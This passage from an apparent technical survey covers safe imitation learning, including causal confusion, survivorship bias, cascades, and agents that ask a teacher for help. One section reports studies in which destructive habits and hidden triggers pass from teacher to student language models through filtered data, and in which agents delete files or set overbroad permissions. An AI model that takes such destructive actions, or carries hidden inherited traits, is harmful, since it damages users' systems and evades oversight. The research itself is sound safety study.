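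With this addition, the agents came to rely on the experts when the penalty was 1.5 points, but learned to find the order for themselves when there was no penalty. Ndousse and colleagues had to train the experts with a small penalty first and then raise it, because an agent that faced a large penalty from the start learned to avoid the tiles. The learners could avoid heavily penalised exploration only because the experts had explored while the penalty was small.

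Results varied widely between training runs, with some agents matching or surpassing the experts and others never learning the task. The best agents waited while an expert tried the tiles and took any penalties, then followed it along the correct route. This lowered the learner's exploration risk but not the expert's, so if the penalty were a crash, the expert would still be exposed to it.

Agents that learn by following an expert can also become dependent on it. When Borsa and colleagues removed the expert, their learner waited in the starting room for it to appear. They fixed this by gradually increasing how often the expert was hidden during training, from 25% of the time to 100%. Ndousse and colleagues' agents likewise stopped exploring when they were alone, which was safe but earned little reward. When they changed one agent's training to 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts, it could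 still follow experts but could also act alone. It then did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

Agents that had learned to follow experts also did better with new experts in new environments than agents trained by behavioural cloning, because they could adjust to what the new experts were doing. In all three tests, the cloned agents did worse than the experts they had copied.

### Copying under danger in animals

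Biologists have studied the same trade-off. The review *Fishy culture in a changing world* describes learning directly as accurate but slow and potentially dangerous, and copying as quick but potentially misleading. If animals weigh these drawbacks, they should copy more when danger is greater, a strategy known as "copy when asocial learning is costly".

Webster and Laland (2008), in *Social Learning Strategies and Predation Risk*, tested this on minnows. Under different levels of simulated danger from predators, each fish chose between two feeding places, one of which other fish had demonstrated. When the risk was high, the minnows spent more time at the demonstrated place, even if their own earlier experience conflicted with the demonstration.

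Danger over several generations may have a different effect. In *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, Vila-Pouca, De Waele and colleagues (2026) bred guppies from the survivors of predator attacks for three generations, letting about 19% survive each time. Control fish could see and smell the predator but were safe from it. The researchers then gave 50 descendants a colour-choice task in a safe tank, after showing each fish a video of another guppy choosing correctly or incorrectly.

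Among the fish that learned the task, control fish that had watched a wrong choice needed 1.8 times as many trials as those that had watched a right one. For fish descended from the survivors, the video made no significant difference. This result counts against the idea that a dangerous history always favours copying. It does not contradict the minnow experiment, because the sample was small and tests in a safe tank can't show how these fish would behave near a predator. Vila-Pouca and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which current danger had opposite effects on social learning in two guppy populations.

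According to *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, theory predicts that people will copy others when exploring for themselves is costly or inaccurate, but participants in laboratory experiments consistently underuse what others know.

### Sharing the location of hazards

Agents can also share information about danger directly. Li, Rahimian and Fang (2025), in *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity*, simulated 50 foragers searching an area that contained both resources and hazards. A forager that hit a hazard broadcast the hazard's location to all others within a distance $\rho$, and they steered away from it. Foragers also broadcast the locations of resources over the same distance, which drew others in.

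The group's score was based on the resources it collected, minus a penalty of 20, 75 or 200 for each hazard it hit. The best value of $\rho$ increased with the penalty, because each warning prevented a larger loss. But if $\rho$ was too large, too many foragers headed for the same resources, and the late arrivals found little left.

These foragers followed fixed rules instead of learning a policy, so the model addresses the value of warnings but not how agents learn to heed them. It suggests that a fleet of robots should share warnings about hazards more widely when accidents are more serious. A warning can keep the other robots from repeating a mistake, but only after one robot has made it.

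### Why improvement requires exploration

A learner that only copies rarely does better than its demonstrator. It may leave out some of a pilot's random mistakes, but copying won't lead it to choose an action that the pilot consistently avoids, even if that action would bring more reward. Foster and colleagues define the aim of imitation as performing close to the demonstrator, who need not be optimal. Abbeel and Ng's loop also stops once the learner is about as good as the pilot, though the learner may do better by chance.

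Copying can even preserve an inferior method. Vila-Pouca and colleagues describe an older experiment in which guppies learned a long route to food from trained companions. The group kept using this route after untrained fish had replaced all the trained ones, and fish that had followed the long route learned the short one more slowly than fish with no companions to copy.

The learners that surpassed the agents they learned from also learned from a reward. Ng and colleagues' controller hovered more steadily than the pilot because it had optimised a reward in a model, and the best followers in Ndousse and colleagues' experiment outperformed the experts by learning from rewards of their own. A cloned policy can also use a reward to improve, but it has to try actions that the demonstrator did not take. It starts out much safer than a random policy, but even a small share of random actions brings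 back the risk of a crash.

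## Finding and removing unsafe behaviour that has been copied

A cloned policy starts out safer than a random one only if the behaviour it copied is safe for the learner as well as for the demonstrator. Copied unsafe behaviour is harder to notice than copying errors that grow over a run, because a learner can match the recorded demonstrations perfectly and still be dangerous. The right remedy depends on how the danger arose.

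### Demonstrations that are dangerous for the learner

Some demonstrators are careless, and behavioural cloning trains the learner to copy them. If a driver habitually follows the car in front too closely, leaving more room counts as an error. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a language-model agent to solve problems with file permissions by letting every user read, change and run the file. The agent's first change of permissions did this in 43 of 84 realistic computer tasks. The original model never did it.

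Other behaviour is safe for the demonstrator but not for the learner, which may lack the same skill or equipment. In an invented example, a gust pushes a helicopter sideways at 3 m/s. A pilot who reacts in a tenth of a second drifts 0.3 m, so hovering a metre from a wall is reasonable. A learner with a control delay of half a second drifts 1.5 m and hits the wall. The learner's body matters too. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot could barely walk with its standard gait after it lost a leg.

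The learner may also lack information. Suppose a driver brakes at a junction only when she sees a car through a gap in the hedge, which happens on 2% of approaches, and the learner's camera doesn't cover the gap. If $z$ is what only the demonstrator can see, cloning with the logarithmic loss and unlimited data leads to

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s, z).$$

The learner brakes at random on 2% of approaches, whether or not a car is coming, so it fails to brake for 98% of the cars. A learner that minimises disagreements with the driver never brakes, and still agrees with the driver 98% of the time. More recordings of the same kind would not help. Engineers can avoid the problem by restricting the demonstrator to the learner's own sensors and controls during recording, although this may make the demonstrations worse.

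### Copying a coincidence instead of a cause

Extra information can also make a copied policy worse. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A learner trained on recordings that show the light may learn to brake only when the light is on. When that learner drives, the light stays off until the learner brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A learner that can't see the dashboard has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and drives well.

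This is causal confusion, in which a learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. While the demonstrator drives, the light is correlated with the next action because the previous action affects the light and also tends to match the next action. Once the learner drives, its own actions control the light, and that correlation no longer holds.

The previous action is a common false cue. If a policy makes ten decisions a second and the driver switches between braking and not braking once every ten seconds, repeating the last action is correct 99% of the time. But a policy that only does this will never start braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

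Testing the policy on recordings held out from training won't reveal the fault. In the video game Pong, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the screen as a small symbol, and the learner predicted the expert's actions better but played worse. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues with cars in a realistic video game. A policy that could see the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that couldn't, but it drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and 2.94 interventions against 1.30. The collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence on their own, but the policy with the history also covered only about half the distance.

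De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which features matter:

1. Engineers split the state into $n$ separate features. Each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives $2^n$ possible combinations.
2. They train one network with randomly chosen features hidden, so that it contains a policy for every combination.
3. They run policies that use different combinations and record the total reward of each run. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most.
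4. A regression estimates which features go with better results, and the engineers keep the best combination.

On two simple control tasks, the version that used rewards found the true causes within tens of episodes. The version that asked the expert also worked on these tasks, but not on the Atari games. On the control tasks, it asked far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on one of them. Both versions run policies that may rely on the wrong cause, including one that brakes only when the light is on, so a physical system would need a simulator or an overseer for this stage. The method also depends on separating the features properly. Results got worse when de Haan and colleagues mixed the features together on one task.

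In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead vary the state in which a run starts, which breaks some of the accidental correlations without asking the expert more questions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a true cause, but they tested it on only two small control tasks. The copycat paper's method learns entirely from recordings but requires knowing in advance that the previous action is the false cue.

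*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists newer cases, such as robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It finds that no specialised fix has been shown to work beyond the type of case it was designed for. Querying the expert, as DAgger does, is a general remedy but requires a lot of work from the expert.

### When the recordings leave out the failures

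Even a correct copy of the causes can be unsafe if the recordings come only from survivors. Suppose a risky manoeuvre saves fuel but causes a crash on 1% of flights. Of 1,000 pilots who use it on every flight, about 366 will survive 100 flights. If engineers then record only pilots who are still flying, no pilot in the data will have crashed, and those who use the manoeuvre will look more efficient. Selection had a similar effect in Robb and Hougen's simulations, where large tournaments favoured lucky risk-takers. Recording more survivors would not correct the mistake. Engineers need to know how many pilots started and what happened to those missing from the data.

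Driving data have a related gap. Ordinary drivers rarely collide, so the recordings contain few examples of how to avoid an imminent collision. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that plain cloning could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. They altered the recorded driving to create collisions and departures from the road, penalised the learner for them, and used the resulting policy to drive a real car.

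A later study at Waymo, a self-driving car company, measured what a penalty adds to imitation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Their method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $D$ is the set of recordings and $\lambda$ is now a fixed weight on imitation. The reward $R$ contains only penalties, which start when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the edge of the road. In familiar scenes the recordings guide the policy, and in unfamiliar ones the penalties have more influence.

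The researchers ranked scenes by how likely a collision or near miss was, and trained each method on the hardest 10%. A failure is a scene in which the car hits something or leaves the road. MGAIL is an imitation method that trains in a simulator, so its training includes some of its own mistakes.

| Method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the recorded driver |
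|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than plain cloning. Across all scenes, it had no advantage over MGAIL. It also covered less distance, which may explain some of the reduction in failures, although adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

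In a sample of failures that Lu and colleagues examined, MGAIL had 16 clipping collisions and left the road 8 times, while the combined method had 8 clipping collisions and left the road twice. The researchers suggest that MGAIL is insensitive to small collisions because nothing penalises them if the driving otherwise looks realistic. But the combined method had 7 collisions after moving into another lane, and MGAIL had none. The reward did not cover traffic rules, so the policy could learn those only by imitation. In another 15 of the combined method's failures, a simulated road user hit the car. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so some of these collisions might not have happened on a real road.

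### Errors that spread from one copier to the next

Copying becomes riskier when the demonstrators are themselves copying. Suppose people in a line must guess whether an urn contains mostly red or mostly green balls. Each privately draws a ball, which matches the majority colour 60% of the time, and hears all the earlier guesses. If the first two people guess red, a third who draws green has two pieces of evidence for red and one for green, and sensibly guesses red. The third person would guess red after drawing either colour, so the fourth learns nothing from that guess and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade.

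The first two balls are both misleading with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and both correct with probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again, provided that anyone with evenly balanced evidence follows their own ball. The chance that the line ends up in a wrong cascade is therefore

$$\frac{0.16}{0.16+0.36} \approx 0.31,$$

however many people join it. If 19 people instead showed one another their balls, the majority would be wrong only about 19% of the time. A fleet of robots that copied one another's judgement that a route was safe could make the same mistake, and the number of robots in agreement would greatly overstate the evidence.

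A copied habit can also outlast the agents that introduced it. Laland and Williams found that guppies kept taking a long route after all the trained fish had gone. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents that learn from one another could spread harmful behaviour as quickly as useful behaviour, and that the source of the harmful behaviour would be hard to trace. Their argument draws largely on research into human groups and networks.

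A laboratory experiment with 606 people suggests that banning imitation would be a mistake. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) had groups of eight guess the colour of such an urn over 20 rounds. Each member drew a new ball every round. In one version, everyone saw all the balls. In another, they also saw one another's past guesses, which added no information about the urn. People who saw the guesses were right about 5 percentage points more often, with a standard error of 2.8 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

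This is probably because people sometimes miscount the balls, and seeing others' guesses helped them correct their mistakes. They relied on the guesses mainly when there were nearly equal numbers of each colour. In those cases they chose the majority colour 79% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw only the balls.

Imitation also helped when people saw only their own balls. Seeing others' guesses then raised the share of correct answers by 7.6 percentage points (standard error 1.9). But groups of eight did no better than groups of four here, as one would expect if many guesses repeated the same evidence. Agranov and colleagues conclude that "too much imitation is harmful", because a group that only copies makes no use of the balls its members see. The experiment shows that imitation can improve judgement, but a wrong guess cost participants at most $15, so it does not show that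 it is safe to copy an action that could destroy the learner.

Selective copying can preserve some of the benefit. *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rules about when to copy, such as only when uncertain, from rules about whom to copy, such as the most successful. In its simulations, groups searched for a moving reward zone that each agent could detect only from inside. Agents that copied a random member scored little better than agents that ignored one another. Agents tend to stop when they find the reward, and those that used this to infer who had found it did much better, even in groups of three. In an experiment with 682 people, scores rose more with group size than the simpler copying rules predicted.

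An agent's apparent success is a less reliable reason to copy it when failure is dangerous. A robot may stop because it has reached its goal or because it has broken down, and copying the most successful survivor ignores agents that may have behaved the same way and failed. Selective copying therefore needs records of failures as well as successes. It also needs some agents that judge for themselves, or the others will have nothing new to copy.

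### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Developers of language models often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This is called distillation. If the teacher behaves dangerously, developers can remove examples of that behaviour from its output before training the student, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this can fail. In one experiment, they gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies could pass on in the same way. The researchers found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

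Dang and colleagues tested whether an agent could inherit a dangerous habit in this way:

1. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something or close an account.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for tasks that never called for deletion, such as producing a report.
3. A filter discarded every plan that contained any of 25 word patterns related to deletion or named a destructive tool.
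4. They trained a student on the remaining plans.
5. They gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete the file or do something reversible, such as archive it.

The student's first substantive action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this had nothing to do with the teacher's habit. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%, apparently because the short plans had taught them to commit to an action at once. Dang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which agents could investigate first and their actions took effect in a simulated system:

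| Agent | First action destructive | Runs that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The difference between the last two rows is the best evidence that the habit itself passed from teacher to student, because the teachers in both rows trained on the same tasks in the same format. In the first test, a student from a different model family also became more destructive, but by only 9.3 points. This is poor evidence that habits pass between families, because it is smaller than the 15.2-point increase in the random-task teacher's own student.

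Dang and colleagues then had another language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed 1 of 1,200 plans, and the students' average rate of destructive first actions did not fall. The earlier filter may have created a signal that a plan-by-plan check would miss, because it changed the mix of tasks when it discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of the deletion teacher's plans in the three training runs. However, students of larger models inherited the habit even though the filter kept most of the plans. Dang and colleagues suggest another possibility, that training moves the student's weights towards the teacher's and that models with similar weights share behaviour that never appears in the text.

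Other studies from 2026 disagree about how general the effect is. *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred a hidden trigger and a tendency to hack, but found that the result depended heavily on the exact set-up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their experiment doesn't show whether the effect occurs without it.

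Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a hidden preference can pass from a teacher to a student model without any text from the teacher. The student wrote its own answers, and a judge model with the preference only scored them. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge from a different model. Removing suspicious examples from a teacher's text would not prevent this kind of transfer.

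Some newer checks examine how the data would change the model instead of what the text contains. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, gave a teacher a trait by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The weight changes that training on the teacher's data would cause correlated with that vector, so an auditor who has a vector for a trait might be able to detect the trait in the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that found and blocked hidden traits without harming performance on the intended task. Those traits were preferences for animals, and the result might not hold for a habit of deleting files.

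### Learning from demonstrations known to be bad

When engineers know which demonstrations are dangerous, they can use them as warnings. Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, trained demonstrators to walk into lava in simple grid worlds, and recorded the states they passed through. A learner then received the ordinary reward for reaching its goal plus a bonus in proportion to

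$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_e) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\log\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_e(s)},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the learner spends in state $s$ and $d_e(s)$ is the bad demonstrator's share. A square where the learner spends 20% of its time and the demonstrator 1% adds about 0.6 to the sum. If the shares are the other way round, it subtracts about 0.03. The learner therefore gains by spending its time where the demonstrator did not. Nobody has to record the demonstrator's actions or set a penalty for each hazard.

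With this bonus, learners kept one square further from the lava. They usually learned faster too, taking 304,000 steps instead of 972,000 in one world. The main measure was learning speed, so these results give less information about how often learners entered the lava while learning. In a 3D world with a pavement and a road, learners avoided the road during training. Venuto and colleagues urge caution about the size of that improvement, because results varied with the random starting weights and the road was a large, separate area that was easy to avoid.

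The bonus discourages everything the demonstrator did, including safe behaviour. Even a reckless driver stops at red lights, and in some of the grid worlds the learner had to follow the bad demonstrator's path for a while to reach its goal. The bonus also rewards the learner for visiting a cliff that the demonstrator never approached. Labelling the dangerous part of each recording would be more precise than labelling the whole run. Lu and colleagues mention a project that recorded a drone crashing in various ways and trained it on both crashes and safe flights, which shows the learner where safe behaviour ends.

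### Inferring limits from an expert's choices

Good demonstrations also contain evidence about danger, in what the expert avoids. If a delivery robot's operator always steers it around a lawn, although crossing would save time, the lawn is probably off limits. Constraint inference makes this precise. It assumes that the reward is known and that the expert tends to choose high-reward runs from those the constraint permits. For a proposed set of forbidden states $C$, the probability of $n$ demonstrated runs $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ that all avoid $C$ is

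$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{\tau \text{ avoids } C} e^{R(\tau)}}.$$

Suppose runs across the lawn make up 90% of the sum when nothing is forbidden. Forbidding the lawn then makes each demonstration ten times as probable, and three demonstrations together a thousand times as probable. The learner can treat the inferred ban on crossing the lawn as a safety constraint.

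The inference is only as reliable as the expert. If one careless operator crosses the lawn, crossing it looks permitted, and so do the risky habits of operators who survived them. The inference also cannot identify hazards that the expert had no reason to approach.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, deal with that last gap through caution. They do not try to identify the expert's one true reward. Their learner keeps every reward function under which the expert's policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible return, and chooses the policy whose worst return over that set is highest:

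$$\max_\pi \min_{w \in P_R}\; w \cdot \Psi(\pi)$$

The vector $\Psi(\pi)$ measures how much of each feature, such as each type of ground, the policy encounters. The weights $w$ give the reward for each feature, and $P_R$ is the set of weights that fit the expert's behaviour.

For example, an expert takes a route worth 100 points under one reward function and 70 under another, while a different route is worth 90 under both. With $\epsilon = 25$, the expert's choice fits both functions, since 70 is within 25 of 90. A strict imitator takes the expert's route, but the cautious learner takes the other one because that route's worst result is 90 instead of 70.

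Huang and colleagues showed a learner an expert's behaviour in a small grid with four types of ground, then placed the learner in a larger grid with a fifth type. The learner avoided the unfamiliar type completely and otherwise shared the expert's preferences. In a second experiment, a cart balancing a pole could pass two marked blocks with unknown effects. The learner avoided both blocks when its expert had avoided the blue one and never met the yellow one. After the learner received the policy of a second expert, which had passed the yellow block without trouble, it passed that block too.

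This cautious method doesn't account for how likely each reward function is, so the learner may avoid harmless ground because no expert has crossed it. That is safer than guessing, but it can make a task impossible if every route crosses unfamiliar ground. The method also depends on the designers' list of features. If ice and wet tarmac count as one type of ground, an expert who drives safely on wet tarmac will make ice look safe.

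### Probing the trained policy

Inspecting the data can miss all of these problems, so engineers also have to test the policy itself. To check for causal confusion, they can change one input and hold the rest fixed. For example, a driving policy should brake for the same pedestrian whether the dashboard light is on or off. To check for problems caused by missing equipment or information, they can test the policy with the learner's own delays and blind spots, in a simulator if a mistake could do damage.

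Finding an inherited habit requires tests in which both a safe and a dangerous action are plausible. Such ambiguous tasks exposed the habit in Dang and colleagues' student models. Ordinary tests of ability would have missed it, because the students scored about as well as the original model on knowledge and mathematics. Tests with only clear prohibitions would have made most of them look safe. When the instructions prohibited destruction, the students destroyed something in at most 3% of trials in nearly every condition, though the rate reached 14.1% in one.

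Engineers have to test the exact policy they intend to use. Three students trained by the same procedure took a destructive first action in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. When Dang and colleagues removed the single plan that their checking model had flagged and trained again, the second student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Behaviour can get worse after the data is cleaned, so each retrained policy needs a new test.

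Probes can also miss behaviour that appears only after a particular cue, because a tester who doesn't know the cue may never produce it. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive when it saw a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit the behaviour, but *Beyond Owls* did transfer a hidden trigger in a different set-up. If the task doesn't require deletion, the operator can withhold the deletion tool, which works even if the model still has the destructive habit.

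## Letting the learner ask a teacher in unfamiliar situations

A policy copied from demonstrations will eventually reach a state that no demonstration covers, however carefully engineers check it. The agent can then guess or ask a teacher. If it asked at every step, the teacher would be choosing every action, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask.

### Why trying everything destroys the agent

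The destruction theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, shows what happens to an agent that insists on learning everything for itself. It concerns agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from then on in environment $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could expect. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

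$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big(V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\Big) = 0$$

in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. Because both values count only what can still be earned, even an agent stuck in a trap can pass.

The theorem's one assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, they prove that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because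 a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself.

The proof shows that such an agent must try everything, again and again:

1. Suppose the agent jumps off a cliff ten times and then never again, although it keeps coming to cliffs.
2. Some other computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh jump, and gives maximum reward forever after it. The agent's guarantee has to cover this environment too.
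3. Because the agent never makes the eleventh jump, it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, one more jump would be worth 1. The No Heaven assumption keeps the value of what the agent actually does below that, so the agent never becomes optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

The agent must therefore keep jumping as long as it keeps coming to cliffs. If each jump has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying it, its chance of surviving $m$ jumps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 1,000, its chance of surviving 10,000 jumps is below 1 in 20,000.

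The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens, and it applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable environment, which no practical learner has. A designer can avoid this result by giving up the guarantee. An agent that weighs probabilities may give it up on its own, as an example from the paper shows. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 25% probability to the second action giving rewards from the start and a 50% probability to it never giving any. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and the agent does better by never trying it again.

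Such an agent may also stop before it has found anything useful. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a guarantee that an agent could meet without trying everything or giving up.

### Leaving the exploration to the teacher

The Mentee agent leaves exploration to a teacher, called the mentor. When it needs to learn something, it hands control to the mentor, who must avoid the dangers but doesn't have to be good at the task.

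1. Mentee starts with a probability for each possible environment and for each policy that the teacher might be following.
2. At each step it works out how much it expects to learn if the teacher acts for the next $m$ steps. The measure is the information gain,
$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_{\nu,\pi} w'(\nu,\pi)\,\log\frac{w'(\nu,\pi)}{w(\nu,\pi)},$$
where $w$ is the probability Mentee now gives to a pair of environment and teacher policy, and $w'$ is the probability it would give afterwards. If Mentee is evenly divided between two environments and one observation settles the matter, the gain is $\log 2$, or one bit.
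3. Let $V_{m,k}$ be the gain that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, from $m$ steps of the teacher's control. For every $m$ and every $k$ below $m$, Mentee calculates $p_{m,k} = \eta V_{m,k}/m$, capped at 1, where $\eta$ sets how readily it defers. It then hands control to the teacher with probability $\beta$, a weighted average of all these numbers. The weight on $p_{m,k}$ is $1/(m^3+m^2)$, so short periods of teaching count most.
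4. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected return according to its current beliefs.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with ordinary discounting, $\beta$ falls to zero and Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the teacher's. This is because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If $\beta$ kept returning to some fixed level above zero, Mentee would gain information without limit.

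The guarantee covers only exploration, which is only as safe as the teacher. Mentee can still take a fatal action when pursuing reward because it has wrongly predicted the result, and Cohen and colleagues state that there is "no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole". The comparison with the teacher also starts from Mentee's current situation, so if Mentee has fallen into a trap that the teacher couldn't escape either, it still counts as matching the teacher.

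They tested a simplified version on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that would make the agent lose 30 points on every step from then on. The teacher knew where the traps were and moved at random among the safe squares. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the teacher and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the teacher on about 7% of steps. A teacher is unlikely to know the dangers this completely in a messier environment.

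### Delegating actions that could be traps

A stronger guarantee is possible in a narrower class of problems. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, measures an agent by its regret, which is the gap between its expected return and that of the best policy, counted from the start. If the agent falls into a trap, its regret includes everything it loses as a result.

In every state, Kosoy's teacher must avoid any action that lowers the best long-run reward still available, and must have a probability of more than $\epsilon$ of taking a long-term optimal action. Even a very mediocre teacher can meet these conditions. For example, if an agent faces a row of slot machines and none of them can do lasting harm, a teacher who picks machines at random qualifies. The agent would get little reward by always deferring to that teacher, so it has to learn to do better.

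1. The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment responds and how the teacher behaves.
2. At the start of each interval it draws one hypothesis, with likelier ones having a greater chance, and follows the best policy for it.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the teacher would sometimes take that action in that state under every hypothesis still in play. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, because the teacher never enters one. If even one hypothesis disagrees, the agent delegates the step to the teacher.
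4. It updates the probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the agent's horizon, roughly how many steps ahead it looks. Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than $H^{3/4}$ and that the number of delegations grows like $H^{1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on total regret rises eightfold, so the bound on regret per step halves, while the number of delegations only doubles.

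The true environment has to be among the hypotheses, and the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions must all be finite. The bound on regret contains a factor of about $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so doubling $N$ nearly triples the bound. A helicopter in wind would need an enormous number of hypotheses. Because the agent discards unlikely hypotheses, there is also a small risk that it discards the true one and then trusts an action that the teacher would never take.

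### How often an agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a list of possible environments. At each step $t$ their agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the teacher, who then acts. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these numbers, and the agent's regret is how far that product falls short of the teacher's:

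$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the teacher's policy. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, because surviving a step doesn't reveal how risky it was, so it learns only from the teacher's answers.

Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero, which is much stricter than the usual aim in learning theory, where only the average regret per step has to shrink. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has an error rate of 0.1%, which is excellent for predicting the next word of a text message. But if each mistake had a 1% chance of killing a patient, about ten patients would die.

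For this to be possible, answers must carry over from one situation to similar ones. Their assumption, local generalisation, is that for some constant $L$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

In words, using the teacher's answer for situation $x'$ in situation $x$ adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between them.

Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the teacher never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the safe action in each independent of the others, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. At least 90% of the sections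 never get a question, and in those the agent guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but 450,000 wrong guesses leave a chance of survival of about $e^{-11}$, or less than 1 in 50,000.

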